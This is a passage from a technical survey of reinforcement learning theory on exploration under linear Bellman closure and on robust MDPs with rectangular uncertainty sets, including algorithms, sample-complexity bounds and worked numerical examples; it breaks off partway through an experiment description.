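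Their algorithm, PSDP-UCB, works backward from the last step. At each step it fits the total of the rewards and bonuses collected by following the policies already chosen for later steps. Those policies are greedy, so their Q-functions are linear under closure, and the regression targets are linear on average. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is at most

Hd²(H⁴B³d√A/ε)^(12A+4),

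where B limits the length of the weight vectors and ε is now the permitted loss. For any fixed number of actions, this is polynomial in everything else. But even with two actions the exponent is 28, and for d = H = 10 the bound exceeds 10¹⁴⁰ episodes. The result proves that exploration bonuses can work under closure, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

### Noise outside the span of the data

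Wu and colleagues allow any number of actions but require deterministic transitions. The starting states and rewards can still be random.

Some algorithms add random noise to the fitted weights instead of using bonuses, so the value estimates are sometimes optimistic but remain linear. Ordinarily, the noise would have to exceed the regression error, which includes the noise from later steps, so the noise would grow exponentially with the horizon. Algorithms for linear MDPs prevent this by clipping the value estimates.

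Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the rewards and the future values separately. With deterministic transitions, the targets for the future values contain no sampling noise. By closure, some linear function matches all of them exactly, and its predictions are correct for every feature vector in the span of the earlier data. The algorithm therefore adds noise to the future-value weights only in directions perpendicular to that span, while the reward weights get ordinary noise.

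The perpendicular noise can still be exponentially large, but it can only do limited damage. Whenever an episode reaches a feature vector outside the span, the span at that step gains a dimension. This can happen at most d times per step, or dH times in all, and an episode can lose at most H. With known rewards, total regret is therefore about dH², up to logarithmic factors, however many episodes the learner plays. With unknown rewards it is at most about

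d^(5/2)H^(5/2) + d²H^(3/2)√K.

Getting within ε of optimal takes about d⁴H³/ε² episodes, or 10⁷ for d = H = 10 and ε = 1.

The computational difficulty comes from requiring the regression's fitted function to stay within fixed limits at every state-action pair, including those the learner has never visited. To enforce this, the algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the largest value of φ(s, a)·w over all states and actions. In Tetris, this would mean searching over every possible wall. LSVI-UCB only compares actions in states it has seen.

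### Policy covers and barycentric spanners

Mhammedi and colleagues avoid the search over states. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by trying every action if there are finitely many. It explores first and plans afterwards.

The exploration phase builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together collect the data the planner needs. Under Bellman completeness, these data must cover feature directions rather than individual states. If the agent follows one policy until step h and a greedy policy from then on, the expected reward from step h onward is linear in the first policy's expected feature vector at that step. Data from d policies are therefore enough if their expected feature vectors span those of all the others.

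The coefficients also have to be small, or errors will grow. A C-barycentric spanner of a set of vectors is a choice of d vectors from the set such that every other vector in it is a weighted sum of them, with coefficients between −C and C. Suppose the expected feature vectors are (p, 1 − p), with p anywhere between 0 and 1. The vectors with p = 0 and p = 1 form a spanner with C = 1. If we instead choose those with p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, C has to be 3, because the vector with p = 0 needs the coefficients 3 and −2 found earlier.

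A finite set of vectors that spans the space has a spanner with C = 1, namely the d vectors in the set whose matrix has the largest determinant in absolute value. If another vector in the set had a coefficient of 1.5 on one of them, swapping the two would multiply the determinant by 1.5.

A learner working from samples can find only an approximate spanner. If the cover misses a direction at one step, the learner may fail to find policies that reach other directions at the next, and the gaps can widen over the horizon. Other algorithms control this by ignoring states that are hard to reach, which closure doesn't allow. Mhammedi and colleagues instead use deterministic transitions to identify the relevant directions exactly. At each step h, their method works as follows:

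1. Keep a subspace containing the feature directions found so far, which is empty at first.
2. For each perpendicular direction v, invent a reward of φ·v at step h and zero before it. Find the best policy for this reward by LSVI, using the covers from earlier steps. Repeat with −φ·v.
3. Play the resulting policies. If one of them leaves the subspace often enough, add it to the cover and add a new direction to the subspace.
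4. When no policy passes this test, move on to step h + 1.

The regressions in the second item have no noise, since the transitions are deterministic and the algorithm chose the rewards itself. The resulting policy is therefore the best one for nearly every starting state, rather than only on average. If this policy rarely leaves the subspace, no other policy can leave it much more often. The subspace can grow at most d times.

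Later samples must also cover the new direction. Suppose we draw n + 1 vectors independently from the same distribution in d dimensions. At most d of them can lie outside the span of the others, so by symmetry the last one does so with probability at most d/(n + 1). With ten features and 999 earlier samples, this probability is at most 1 per cent.

After exploring, the algorithm estimates the reward weights using data from an approximate spanner. It then treats the estimated rewards as exact and plans with LSVI on data from the cover. These regressions need no constraint on unseen states.

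The total number of episodes is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it is large. With the settings in the proof, each test in the third item takes about d⁶H⁶/ε² episodes, which is about 10¹² for d = H = 10 and ε close to 1.

### The dispute over bounded weights

Eleanor and PSDP-UCB both assume a limit on the length of the weight vectors, √d for Eleanor and B for PSDP-UCB. Wu and colleagues object that closure implies no such limit. In their earlier example, a feature vector of length 0.01 needs weights of length about 100. They add that the weights of the optimal value function can grow exponentially over a long horizon.

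The assumption matters less for Eleanor. Zanette and colleagues use it to limit the bias from the ridge penalty, and say they could relax it by using pseudo-inverses, though this would complicate the analysis. The bound for PSDP-UCB with two actions contains B to the power of 84, so B = 100 multiplies the number of episodes by 10¹⁶⁸.

Mhammedi and colleagues agree with the objection. They place a limit of √d on only the weights of the one-step rewards. Their noisy regressions involve only these weights, so the Q-function weights can be arbitrarily large.

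The objection is weaker if the learner knows every feature vector that can occur. It can compute a G-optimal design, with average matrix Λ, and replace each φ by Λ^(−1/2)φ/√d. The new features have length at most 1, because φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at most d. Any linear function with values between −1 and 1 has a weight vector of length at most √d in the new features, and closure still holds. If the short feature vector in the example is the only one at its step, the rescaling increases its length from 0.01 to 1 and reduces the weight from 100 to 1.

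Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes such a design as an input, so it could rescale the features this way. A learner that sees features only in the states it visits can't compute the design in advance, so a limit on the weights does restrict it.

### Random transitions and many actions

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published algorithm that explores in polynomial time under closure alone when transitions are random and there are many actions, and no proof that this is impossible. Golowich and Moitra cite results that, when only Q* is linear, no efficient algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

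The two methods for deterministic transitions don't extend easily, because both rely on regressions that fit their targets exactly. With random transitions, the targets are noisy and the predictions are only approximate, even within the span of the data. The method of Wu and colleagues would need to add noise inside the span too, where it could grow from step to step. Mhammedi and colleagues test for new directions with policies that are the best for nearly every starting state when the fits are exact, and this would no longer hold.

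The obstacle seems to be exploration rather than planning. Golowich and Moitra's offline algorithm runs in polynomial time under closure with random transitions if the data already cover a good policy.

A similar pattern appears when every policy's Q-function is linear. Frozen Policy Iteration, by Ke and colleagues, needs deterministic transitions. Xia, Qiu and Tong (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration for MDPs with Stochastic Transitions under Linear Qπ Realizability*, extend the algorithm to random transitions, but the learner must be given a reference policy that visits each state-action pair at least 1/C times as often as the optimal policy does. Their bound is about d²H⁷C/ε³ episodes. If the reference policy acts at random, C can be as large as A^H, which is over a million for two actions and 20 steps.

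## When the robust Bellman operator keeps functions linear

The guarantees so far assume that the transition probabilities stay the same after learning. A controller trained in a simulator, or on last year's data, may face different ones in use. Robust methods therefore plan for the worst case over an uncertainty set, a set of transition models around the nominal model that produced the data. This changes the backup, and least squares is again reliable only if the new backup maps linear functions to linear functions. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) note in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that common function classes lack this property. A linear nominal model doesn't guarantee it, because the uncertainty set also needs a structure that matches the features.

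### The robust Bellman operator and rectangular sets

Let Uₕ(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows after action a in state s at step h. The robust Bellman operator is

(Tₕ^rob f)(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + min over P in Uₕ(s, a) of E[ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) ], where s′ follows P.

It is common to imagine an adversary who picks P. If Uₕ(s, a) contains only the nominal distribution, this is the ordinary operator.

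Like the ordinary backup, the robust backup is a contraction under discounting, because taking the smallest of several averages can't increase the largest difference between two guesses. Exact robust value iteration therefore converges, as Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* for every compact uncertainty set. However, the limit is not always the true worst-case value.

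Suppose a process gives a reward of 1 only if it passes two stages. It passes the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, for an unknown q between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of passing both is then at least 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. But robust backups minimize over q separately at each stage. They use q = 0.75 for the second stage and q = 0.25 for the first, which gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a value that no single q in this range produces.

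Rectangular sets avoid the problem by letting the adversary make separate choices. They differ in what the adversary can choose separately:

- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the distribution for each state-action pair varies independently of all the others.
- In an s-rectangular set, states vary independently, but the distributions for different actions in one state may depend on each other.
- In an r-rectangular set, r factor distributions vary independently, and the distribution for each state-action pair is a fixed, known mixture of them.
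- A d-rectangular set has the same form, with the d components of a linear MDP as the factors and the features as the mixture weights.

Without any such structure, Grand-Clément shows, computing the worst-case value of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

### A linear nominal model is not enough

Suppose all rewards are zero and the next state is a fail state with value 0, a state x with value 1, or a state y with value 4. One component distribution puts all its probability on x and the other on y. The fail state has its own feature. Elsewhere the features are (p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of moving to x.

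If x has one action, with p = 1, and y has three, with p = 0, 0.5 and 0.75, then the weights 1 and 4 produce these values, so V is the greedy value function of a linear function. The ordinary backup of V is 4 − 3p, which is linear in the features.

Now let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within total variation distance 0.25 of the pair's own nominal distribution, so that the adversary can move up to 0.25 of the probability. The adversary moves it from the best outcomes to the fail state:

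- For p = 1, the probability of x falls to 0.75, and the worst case is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.
- For p = 0, the probability of y falls to 0.75, and the worst case is 0.75 × 4 = 3.
- For the equal mixture, p = 0.5, the adversary takes everything from y, and the worst case is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5.

A linear function would have to give the equal mixture a value of 1.875, the average of 0.75 and 3. No weights fit all three values, so the linear functions are not closed under the robust operator, even though the nominal model is a linear MDP.

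The shape of the set causes this failure, and some (s,a)-rectangular sets do keep backups linear. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses a contamination set, in which a share R of the probability can go anywhere and the rest follows the nominal distribution. The worst case is then

(1 − R) × (nominal expected value) + R × (smallest value).

With R = 0.25, the three backups are 0.75, 1.875 and 3, which are linear. The same holds in any linear MDP, because the features can represent the constant in the last term. Ordinary Bellman completeness is also enough if some weights produce the constant function. The drawback is that every outcome keeps at least 1 − R of its nominal probability, so the uncertainty set excludes changes that mainly affect the best outcomes.

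### The d-rectangular set

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Ma and colleagues with proposing d-rectangular sets for linear MDPs in 2022. These sets require a nominal model of the mixture form described earlier, where the features are non-negative and the components μ₁⁰, …, μ_d⁰ are probability distributions.

The set allows each component to move a limited distance. For a divergence D, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and a radius ρ, let Uᵢ contain every distribution μ with D(μ ‖ μᵢ⁰) ≤ ρ. The distributions allowed for a state-action pair are then the mixtures

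Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ, with each μᵢ in Uᵢ.

Let V be any bounded function of the next state. The worst case for a pair is

min over μ₁, …, μ_d of Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) E_μᵢ[V] = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) νᵢ, where νᵢ = min over μ in Uᵢ of E_μ[V].

The minimisation over all the components splits into d separate ones. The minimum for component i, νᵢ, is the same for every state and action, so the robust backup is φ(s, a)·(θ + ν). The ordinary backup uses the expected value of V under component i instead of νᵢ.

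The derivation does not depend on the shape of V or the choice of divergence, so the robust backup of every bounded function is linear, including functions with exploration bonuses or clipping. Every policy therefore has a linear robust Q-function, which is its worst-case expected reward from each state-action pair. Liu and Xu (2024) state the result in this last form in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*.

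In the example, the component on x has a worst case of ν₁ = 0.75 and the component on y has ν₂ = 3. The equal mixture now gives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.875, as linearity requires:

| p | Nominal backup | Ball around the pair's own distribution | d-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.3125 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.875 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

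The worst distribution for the equal mixture puts 0.25 on the fail state and 0.375 on each of x and y. To take the full 0.25 from y, the adversary would have to move half of the component on y, which is twice the allowed distance.

### What the proof needs

The proof needs non-negative features to take φᵢ(s, a) outside the minimum, because multiplying by a negative number turns a minimum into a maximum. Suppose the two components for the same transitions are the equal mixture and the distribution on y. Moving to x with certainty then has features (2, −1), since twice the equal mixture minus the distribution on y leaves only x. Minimising over both components gives 2 × 1.5 − 4 = −1, while the linear formula gives 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0. The value −1 is below every value of V because the perturbed combination has a negative probability and is no longer a distribution.

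The sets Uᵢ must also be the same for all state-action pairs, because otherwise ν would depend on s and a. If the equal mixture had a radius of zero while the other pairs kept 0.25, its backup would be 2.5 instead of 1.875. But the radius can differ between components and between steps, since this only changes the values νᵢ.

Finally, the components must vary independently. Suppose they share a total distance budget of 0.25. The adversary can use the whole budget on x when p = 1 and on y when p = 0, so those backups are still 0.75 and 3. For the equal mixture it uses the whole budget on y, and the backup is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the backups are again not linear.

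### One worst case for all state-action pairs

A d-rectangular set is generally not (s,a)-rectangular, because all pairs share the same perturbed components. The robust backup still handles each pair separately. This gave the wrong answer in the two-stage example, where the worst q for one stage was the best for the other. A d-rectangular set has no such conflict, because the same μᵢ minimises E_μᵢ[V] for every pair.

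Liu and Xu use this fact to prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the true worst-case values over a finite horizon, and that some deterministic policy is optimal. For discounted problems, Grand-Clément proves the stronger result that every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over the r-rectangular set as over the larger set in which each pair has its own perturbed factors.

He also explains it by adding an intermediate state for each factor. An action first leads to the state for factor i with its known mixture probability, and the adversary then chooses where that state leads. In this expanded process, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.

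These results require rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If rewards also depend on the next state, the next states that are bad may differ from one state-action pair to another. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and one factor, where no stationary policy guarantees an average reward above −1/3 per step. A policy that uses an early transition to guess the factor guarantees −1/4 per step from the third step on. Such rewards also make evaluating a fixed policy NP-hard, even with one factor. Grand-Clément found the proof with ChatGPT. It shows that finding the worst factor would solve a standard hard problem, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph.

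### Total variation and its dual formula

Computing νᵢ directly means searching over distributions on the whole state space. For total variation distance, a dual formula replaces this with a search over one number α between the smallest and largest values of V:

min over μ in Uᵢ of E_μ[V] = max over α of { E_μᵢ⁰[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − min V) }.

The right-hand side never exceeds the left. Capping V at α can only lower its expectation, and the capped function lies between min V and α, so moving at most ρ of the probability lowers its expectation by at most ρ(α − min V). For equality, suppose the adversary moves the ρ of probability with the highest values to the state with the lowest value, and set α to the lowest value from which it takes probability. For the component on y, α = 4 gives 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 3. For the component on x, α = 1 gives 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

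The expectation in the formula is under the nominal component, which matters because the learner has data only from the nominal model. In a linear MDP, the nominal expectation of min(V, α) is linear in the features for every α, and its weights are the d expectations used in the formula. Ordinary Bellman completeness doesn't guarantee this linearity, because a capped function is usually not the greedy value function of any linear function.

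Total variation is a common choice because other divergences, such as Kullback–Leibler and chi-square, have dual formulas that are nonlinear in the nominal expectations, which makes estimation harder. Both *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) use total variation with d-rectangular sets.

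### The fail state

The dual formula also contains min V, and finding it could require a search over every state. Liu and Xu avoid this search by assuming a fail state, which pays no reward and never leads anywhere else. Their examples include a robot that has collapsed and a patient who has died. Since rewards are never negative, the fail state has the lowest possible value, which is zero. The formula becomes

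νᵢ = max over α in [0, H] of { E_μᵢ⁰[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

A process without a fail state can gain one at the cost of a single extra feature:

1. Give the fail state the feature vector (1, 0, …, 0) for every action.
2. Put a 0 in front of every other feature vector, so that φ(s, a) becomes (0, φ(s, a)).
3. Add a component that puts all its probability on the fail state, and don't let the adversary change it.
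4. Put a 0 in front of the reward vector θ.

The new features are still non-negative and sum to one, and the rewards and transitions are still linear in them. The fail state has zero reward and leads only to itself, so the extra weight in every robust backup is zero.

This construction preserves linearity, but it changes the robust problem. Without the fail state, the adversary in the example could only move probability from y to x. The component on x would keep its value of 1, and the worst-case value of the component on y would be 4 − 0.25 × 3 = 3.25. With the fail state, these values fall to 0.75 and 3.

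The effect also compounds, because the adversary can send a share ρ of the remaining probability to the fail state at every step. If the nominal model never fails, the worst-case chance of surviving ten transitions is about 6 per cent with ρ = 0.25 and about 90 per cent with ρ = 0.01. An artificial fail state is therefore a poor choice for a process that can't fail, unless ρ is small compared with 1/H.

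### Is the set too convenient?

The d-rectangular set is appealing partly because it is mathematically tractable. Liu and Xu looked for a setting that permits linear robust Q-functions, and *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that separating the components makes function approximation computationally efficient. This tractability doesn't show that real processes change as the set assumes.

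In the earlier example of placing adverts, each placement draws visitors from ten audience groups with known probabilities. A d-rectangular set lets the mix of visitors within each group change, but it doesn't seem to let a placement start reaching different groups.

Grand-Clément's result about the larger set partly resolves the objection. A policy that is robust to shared perturbations is equally robust when each placement has its own perturbation. If no group loses more than a share ρ of its probability for a given placement, we can describe the change as a perturbation of the groups' visitor profiles, in which a share of each shrinking group's visitors now resemble visitors from other groups. With ρ = 0.25, the guarantee covers a group's fall from 20 to 15 per cent of visitors.

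The d-rectangular set excludes larger changes to one group. For p = 0.75 in the table, the ball around the pair's own distribution includes a model in which y becomes impossible and its probability of 0.25 moves to the fail state. A d-rectangular set would need ρ = 1 to include that model, and would then allow every possible distribution.

The ball is more pessimistic, however. If each component moves by at most ρ in total variation, any mixture of them also moves by at most ρ. The d-rectangular set therefore lies inside the ball of the same radius and never gives a lower worst-case value than the ball does. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes the d-rectangular set as less conservative than an (s,a)-rectangular set in certain cases.

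A more serious problem is that the set depends on how we write down the nominal model. Suppose every action has p between 0.25 and 0.75. We can then replace the two components with one that gives x and y probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and another that gives them 0.25 and 0.75. If we adjust the features to match, the nominal transition probabilities stay the same. But the adversary can now take 0.25 from y in both components, so their worst-case values are 0.75 and 2.25, and the equal mixture has a worst-case value of 1.5 instead of 1.875.

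Such a change of coordinates does not affect any backup in an ordinary linear MDP, but it does in a robust one. The components therefore need to correspond to something real, such as audience groups whose behaviour might shift. If they are only a convenient way to factor a matrix, there is little reason to expect real changes to follow them.

### Uncertain mixture weights

If the component transition models are reliable but their weights are not, it makes more sense to perturb the weights. In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) assume that the nominal model is a linear mixture MDP, a weighted sum of d known transition models with the same unknown weights for every state and action. Their uncertainty set contains the mixtures whose weights are close to the nominal ones.

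This set does not keep backups linear. Suppose there are two known models with equal nominal weights, and the adversary can shift either weight to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. For three state-action pairs, let the expected next-step values under the two models be as follows:

| Under model 1 | Under model 2 | Nominal backup | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

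The last row is the average of the other two, but its worst case is 2 instead of 1. The expected values also change with V, so even the nominal backup is not linear in one fixed set of features.

The learner instead estimates the d weights directly. The resulting method has a guarantee but requires a computationally intractable planning subroutine, so Liu and Xu also test two tractable approximate versions. They construct cases in which the smallest (s,a)-rectangular or d-rectangular set covering the linear mixture set is strictly larger than the linear mixture set itself. These cases don't establish a general ranking, because linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs describe different families of processes.

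Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, use a related set built from K transition models, such as inventory models for low, normal and peak demand. At each state the adversary picks a weighted average of the K models, with the same weights for all actions. They argue that such models are easier to interpret than the radius of a ball. For example, raising mean Poisson demand by one unit gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.39 if the mean was 1, but only 0.005 if it was 100. The right radius therefore isn't obvious even when we know how far demand might shift.

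Mixture ambiguity sets, as Li and colleagues call them, don't preserve linearity either. Even if all K models were linear MDPs with the same features, the worst case would involve the smallest of several linear functions, which is usually not linear. Li and colleagues get around this by never fitting a robust backup. To evaluate a policy, they repeat two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's weights fixed and estimate the resulting Q-function by temporal-difference learning with linear features.
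2. Shift the adversary's weights toward the models that give the policy lower values.

With the adversary fixed, the first step is an ordinary evaluation problem. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for accuracy ε, but the features limit how accurate it can be. They must approximate the Q-function for every combination of policy and adversary, which is a form of realizability rather than closure. Policy iteration has a similar advantage, as discussed earlier, because its regression targets come from actual policies and not from the previous estimate.

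### Projecting robust backups onto linear functions

Older methods impose linearity when the robust backup doesn't preserve it. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar and colleagues, 2013) projects the result of each robust backup for a fixed policy onto the linear functions. According to Liu and Xu's 2024 paper, this was the first use of linear function approximation in robust MDPs. The result of the backup is usually not linear, so the projection discards part of it, and repeating the two steps can diverge.

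It can do so even when ordinary value iteration works. Take two states with a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. In the nominal model, each state leads back to itself and gives zero reward. The ordinary backup multiplies every linear function by γ, so closure holds exactly. Now let the adversary move up to 0.25 of the probability to the other state, and suppose all the data come from a run that starts in the first state and therefore stays there.

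If the weight w is negative, the second state has the lower estimate, 2w, and the adversary moves probability toward it. The robust backup at the first state is γ(0.75w + 0.25 × 2w) = 1.25γw. The regression uses only this state, so the new weight is 1.25γw. At γ = 0.95 the weight's magnitude grows by about 19 per cent per sweep, although the correct weight is zero. Sampling from the nominal process, which protected temporal-difference learning from divergence in the ordinary case, doesn't help here because the adversary moves probability to states that the nominal process never visits.

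*Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* rules out such cases with a condition under which the backup followed by the projection is a contraction. As Li and colleagues describe it, no model in the set may make a transition more than 1/γ times as likely as it is under the nominal model. At γ = 0.95, a transition can become at most about 5 per cent more likely. A transition with nominal probability zero must stay impossible at any discount factor, so an adversary who can send probability to a fail state that the nominal model never reaches violates the condition. The condition is unnecessary for a d-rectangular set if the regression recovers each backup exactly, because the projection leaves a linear backup unchanged.

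*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) also projects robust backups, and its proof of contraction again requires a restriction on the discount factor.

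## Learning robust policies by linear regression

With a d-rectangular uncertainty set, a learner can compute a robust backup by estimating the backup's weights, θ + ν, from nominal data. But it must estimate the worst case of each component separately, which takes more informative data than predicting an ordinary backup does.

### DR-LSVI-UCB

Liu and Xu built an exploration algorithm on this idea, called DR-LSVI-UCB. It is a robust version of LSVI-UCB for total variation sets, and it assumes known rewards and a fail state with value zero. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step:

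1. For a truncation level α between 0 and H, replace each recorded next value V̂(s′) with min(V̂(s′), α).
2. Fit the truncated values by ridge regression on the features, which gives a weight vector ẑ(α).
3. For each component i, set ν̂ᵢ to the largest value of ẑᵢ(α) − ρα over all α.
4. Estimate the robust Q-function as φ(s, a)·(θ + ν̂) plus a bonus, clip it between 0 and the number of steps left, and set it to zero in the fail state.
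5. After the first step's estimate is ready, play the greedy policy for one episode in the nominal environment.

In the previous section's example, one component always leads to x, with value 1, and the other to y, with value 4. The radius ρ is 0.25. Without noise, truncating at α = 4 changes neither value, so the weights are (1, 4), and subtracting ρα = 1 leaves (0, 3). Truncating at α = 1 gives the weights (1, 1), and subtracting ρα = 0.25 leaves (0.75, 0.75). The result for the first component is largest at α = 1 and for the second at α = 4, so ν = (0.75, 3), as before.

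Since the components can need different truncation levels, the algorithm may have to combine weights from d different regressions. The bonus therefore has d terms:

β Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) √(Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where Λ is the Gram matrix and (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of its inverse, measures the uncertainty about the i-th weight.

### Why exact closure does not guarantee good estimates

An ordinary regression can predict well even when its individual weights are uncertain. With features (p, 1 − p) and 98 samples at p = 0.5, the LSVI-UCB bonus at p = 0.5 is 0.10β, while the robust bonus is 0.71β. More samples at p = 0.5 never bring the robust bonus below 0.70β.

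This is more than an artefact of the bonus formula. Suppose the data show that an action with p = 0.5 leads to x and y equally often. At least two nominal models fit:

| | One component on x, one on y | Both components split equally between x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal backup | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust backup | 1.875 | 1.5 |

If the only other action has a known worst-case value of 1.7, the best choice depends on which model is right. A learner that can sample only these two actions can't determine which one is, however much data it collects. No algorithm can therefore reliably find the best robust policy, even though robust closure holds exactly and even if the process has a fail state.

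Some coverage condition is therefore unavoidable. Liu and Xu assume that for every policy, at every step, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is at least κ. The loss of an episode is now the gap between the best possible worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy played. Under this assumption, the average loss over K episodes is at most about

dH²/(κ√K).

Since κ can't exceed 1/d, the bound is at best d²H²/√K, which is √d times the average regret bound for LSVI-UCB. For d = H = 10 and an average loss of 1, this means 10⁸ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB.

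The condition is restrictive. If every episode starts in the same state, a deterministic policy produces only one feature vector at the first step, so κ is zero whenever d is at least 2. When the features are one indicator per state-action pair, the condition is unnecessary, because Λ is diagonal and the d-term bonus equals the ordinary one. The bound is then √(H⁴S³A³/K), the same as for LSVI-UCB with d = SA.

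### What the nominal model never shows

A robust learner may also need information about states it never visits in training. Suppose the nominal process always stays on a safe route, but the adversary can push it into a ditch with probability ρ. In the ditch, one action leads back to the route and another keeps the process stuck. The learner never visits the ditch during training, so it can't learn which action leads back.

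In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) adapt an example by Lu and colleagues to prove that this can make learning impossible. They construct two d-rectangular problems and show that every algorithm has an average loss of at least a constant times ρH on one of them, however many episodes it plays.

The fail state removes this difficulty for total variation. It has the lowest value, so the adversary can do the most harm by moving probability only there. The worst-case process then visits every other state no more often than the nominal process does under the same policy. The learner has nothing to learn in the fail state, because its actions there don't matter. This helps only if the real process has such a state, since adding an artificial one changes the problem, as the previous section explained.

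### Upper and lower bounds for online learning

Liu and colleagues improved the online bound with an algorithm called We-DRIVE-U. Like LSVI-UCB++, it weights samples by their estimated variance, keeps its optimistic estimates from increasing, and updates its policy rarely. If κ is at least a constant divided by d, its average loss is at most about

[dH min(1/ρ, H) + H^(3/2)]/√K + d¹⁵H¹³/K.

They also prove that every algorithm has an average loss of at least about d√H min(1/ρ, H)/√K on some problem, for ρ up to 3/4 and large enough K. When d is at least H and K is very large, the two bounds differ by a factor of √H. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) still describes this gap as open.

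The factor min(1/ρ, H) appears because it bounds the range of the robust values. At each step, the adversary can move a fraction ρ of the probability to the worst state. If the values at the next step have range R, the values at this step have range at most 1 + (1 − ρ)R. Repeating this bound gives a geometric series that sums to at most 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the range is at most 4, however long the episode is.

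Liu and colleagues observe that for constant ρ their upper bound is below the lower bound for ordinary linear MDPs. However, these bounds measure absolute loss, and robust values have a smaller range. A loss of 1 is a tenth of the range when values go up to 10, but a quarter when they go up to 4. Dividing the robust lower bound by min(1/ρ, H) gives d√(H/K) for every ρ, so the same relative accuracy is no easier to achieve in the robust setting.

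For d = H = 10 and ρ = 0.25, the leading term falls to 1 after 160,000 episodes. However, with the same values the last term is 10²⁸/K, so the full bound guarantees nothing until K exceeds about 10²⁷. The reduction in computation comes sooner, since in a million episodes We-DRIVE-U changes its policy at most about 1,800 times, whereas DR-LSVI-UCB can change it in every episode.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

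Offline methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes P²MPO, an algorithm that takes the lowest value over the models consistent with the data and over the uncertainty set around each. Liu and Xu call it computationally intractable because it requires exact optimisation over a class of value functions and then over a set of models.

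*Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* replaces this search with LSVI. Its algorithm, DROP, uses the same truncated regressions as DR-LSVI-UCB and subtracts the d-term bonus. It also subsamples the data to keep the regressions at different steps independent. A similar method in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called VA-DRPVI, weights the samples by variance as well. For total variation sets and K recorded episodes, the bounds are:

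| Algorithm | Coverage | Loss at most about |
|---|---|---|
| P²MPO | Partial, with constant C₁ | d²H²√(C₁/K) |
| DROP | Partial, with constant C_rob ≤ dC₁ | dH²√(C_rob/K) |
| DROP | Full, with smallest eigenvalue κ | H²√(d/(κK)) |
| VA-DRPVI | Full, with κ of order 1/d | dH min(1/ρ, H)/√K |

DROP therefore needs fewer samples than P²MPO by a factor of at least d. VA-DRPVI also has a more detailed bound that depends on the dataset. This bound matches a lower bound up to a factor of about √d, so "minimax optimal" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

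"Partial" coverage means that the data only have to cover the optimal robust policy. But they have to cover it under every model in the uncertainty set, and for each component separately. To define C_rob, let Λ now be the average of φφᵀ in the data. C_rob is then the largest value of

d × min(E[φᵢ²], 1/d) × (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

over all components, steps and models in the set, where the expectation follows the optimal robust policy, or 1 if that is larger.

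Suppose p = 0.5 always holds, both under the optimal policy and in the data. An ordinary offline learner would have perfect coverage of that policy, but C_rob would be infinite for the robust learner because the data don't separate the two components. The condition is also hard to check in advance, since the optimal robust policy is unknown and the uncertainty set contains infinitely many models.

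### Two experiments

Liu and Xu compared DR-LSVI-UCB with LSVI-UCB on a small linear MDP with five states, 16 actions, three steps and four features. Each episode starts in x₁. State x₅ is the goal, which gives a reward of 1 per step from the second step on, and x₄ is the fail state. Each action reaches the goal with probability 0.3 plus a term between −b and b, where b is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. In x₂ and x₃, the reward equals this probability. If an action misses the goal, the process almost always moves from x₁ to x₂, or from x₂ to x₃.

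Both algorithms were trained for 100 episodes. In the test environments, a fraction q of the first-step transitions that would have reached the goal lead to the fail state instead. This makes the boldest first action, which looked best in training, the most dangerous.

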